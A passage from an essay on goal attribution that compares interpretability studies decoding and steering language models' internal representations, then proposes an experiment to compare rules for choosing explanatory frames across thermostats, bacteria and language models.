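Like the thermostat's light, activity inside a language model can help predict what the model will do without providing a way to control it. Arghal and colleagues decoded their rough map of the grid from a single layer of their model's activity at the end of the prompt, and about 70% of its squares were correct. When they replaced activity there, one layer at a time, with activity from a grid in which the model or its goal was somewhere else, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. They describe these interventions as preliminary.

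The usefulness of the decoded map also depends on which moves an observer wants to predict. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the true grid is better for predicting all the moves. But 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map, so the map can explain some of the errors. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since more than one of the four possible moves is often optimal.

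In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) started from control instead. They looked for parts of a coding model whose activity on one program could be copied into its processing of another, making it begin the same operation in a different programming language. They found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Copying these heads' output into the model's processing of C++ code triggered the intended operation in up to 96% of cases.

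Sen Sharma and colleagues also used the same activity to predict the model's upcoming operation. The verbal descriptions they produced from it matched the operation more than 90% of the time, several tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began to write it. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these figures may be somewhat high. Cutting the 122 heads off from the task did little harm, but cutting off a larger set of 250 did a lot, so the model does not rely on the 122 alone.

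In these two cases, a representation chosen for control was also good for prediction, but one chosen for prediction was no good for control. The models and tasks were different, so this asymmetry may be a coincidence. A direct comparison would have to apply both selection rules to the same systems.

### An experiment to compare selection rules

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, but it would not be hard to design:

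1. Choose several systems, such as a thermostat, a bacterium and a language model that uses tools. For each, list the candidate frames before collecting any data, and include some without goals.
2. Choose the outcomes that every frame must forecast, in the same units. Otherwise a frame could win by forecasting something easier.
3. Give every frame the same training data and the same amount of computing time.
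4. Have each selection rule pick a frame. One rule picks the most accurate, another the cheapest that is accurate enough, another the best at answering counterfactual questions, and another the best for control.
5. Test all the chosen frames on unseen behaviour, in new environments and under interventions that nobody used in training. Score each one on all four measures.

The last step is important because every rule is likely to do well on its own measure. The thermostat with the light and dial shows what the results might look like. Choosing the more predictive frame would reduce the chance of turning the heater on by 40 percentage points, while choosing the frame that gives more control would reduce accuracy by about 0.39 bits per step.

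If one rule's choices were close to the best on every measure for most systems, observers with different tasks would have a good reason to adopt it. If each rule did well only on its own measure, observers would have to decide how many bits of accuracy a given amount of control was worth, just as Dennett's two observers had to decide how bad an error was. Researchers could also vary the computing time to see whether attributing goals stops being useful once the observer has enough time to run a detailed simulation.

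If a system's workings are known, the experimenters could also use Biehl and Virgo's consistency test to exclude frames with inconsistent beliefs before the tests begin. They would still need one of the other rules to choose among the remaining frames.

The result would also depend on which frames the experimenters chose to test. Inviting biologists, engineers and philosophers to submit their own frames would reduce this problem, and each group could check that the tests included something its frame was good at. The winner would still be only the best of the frames that someone had thought to submit.
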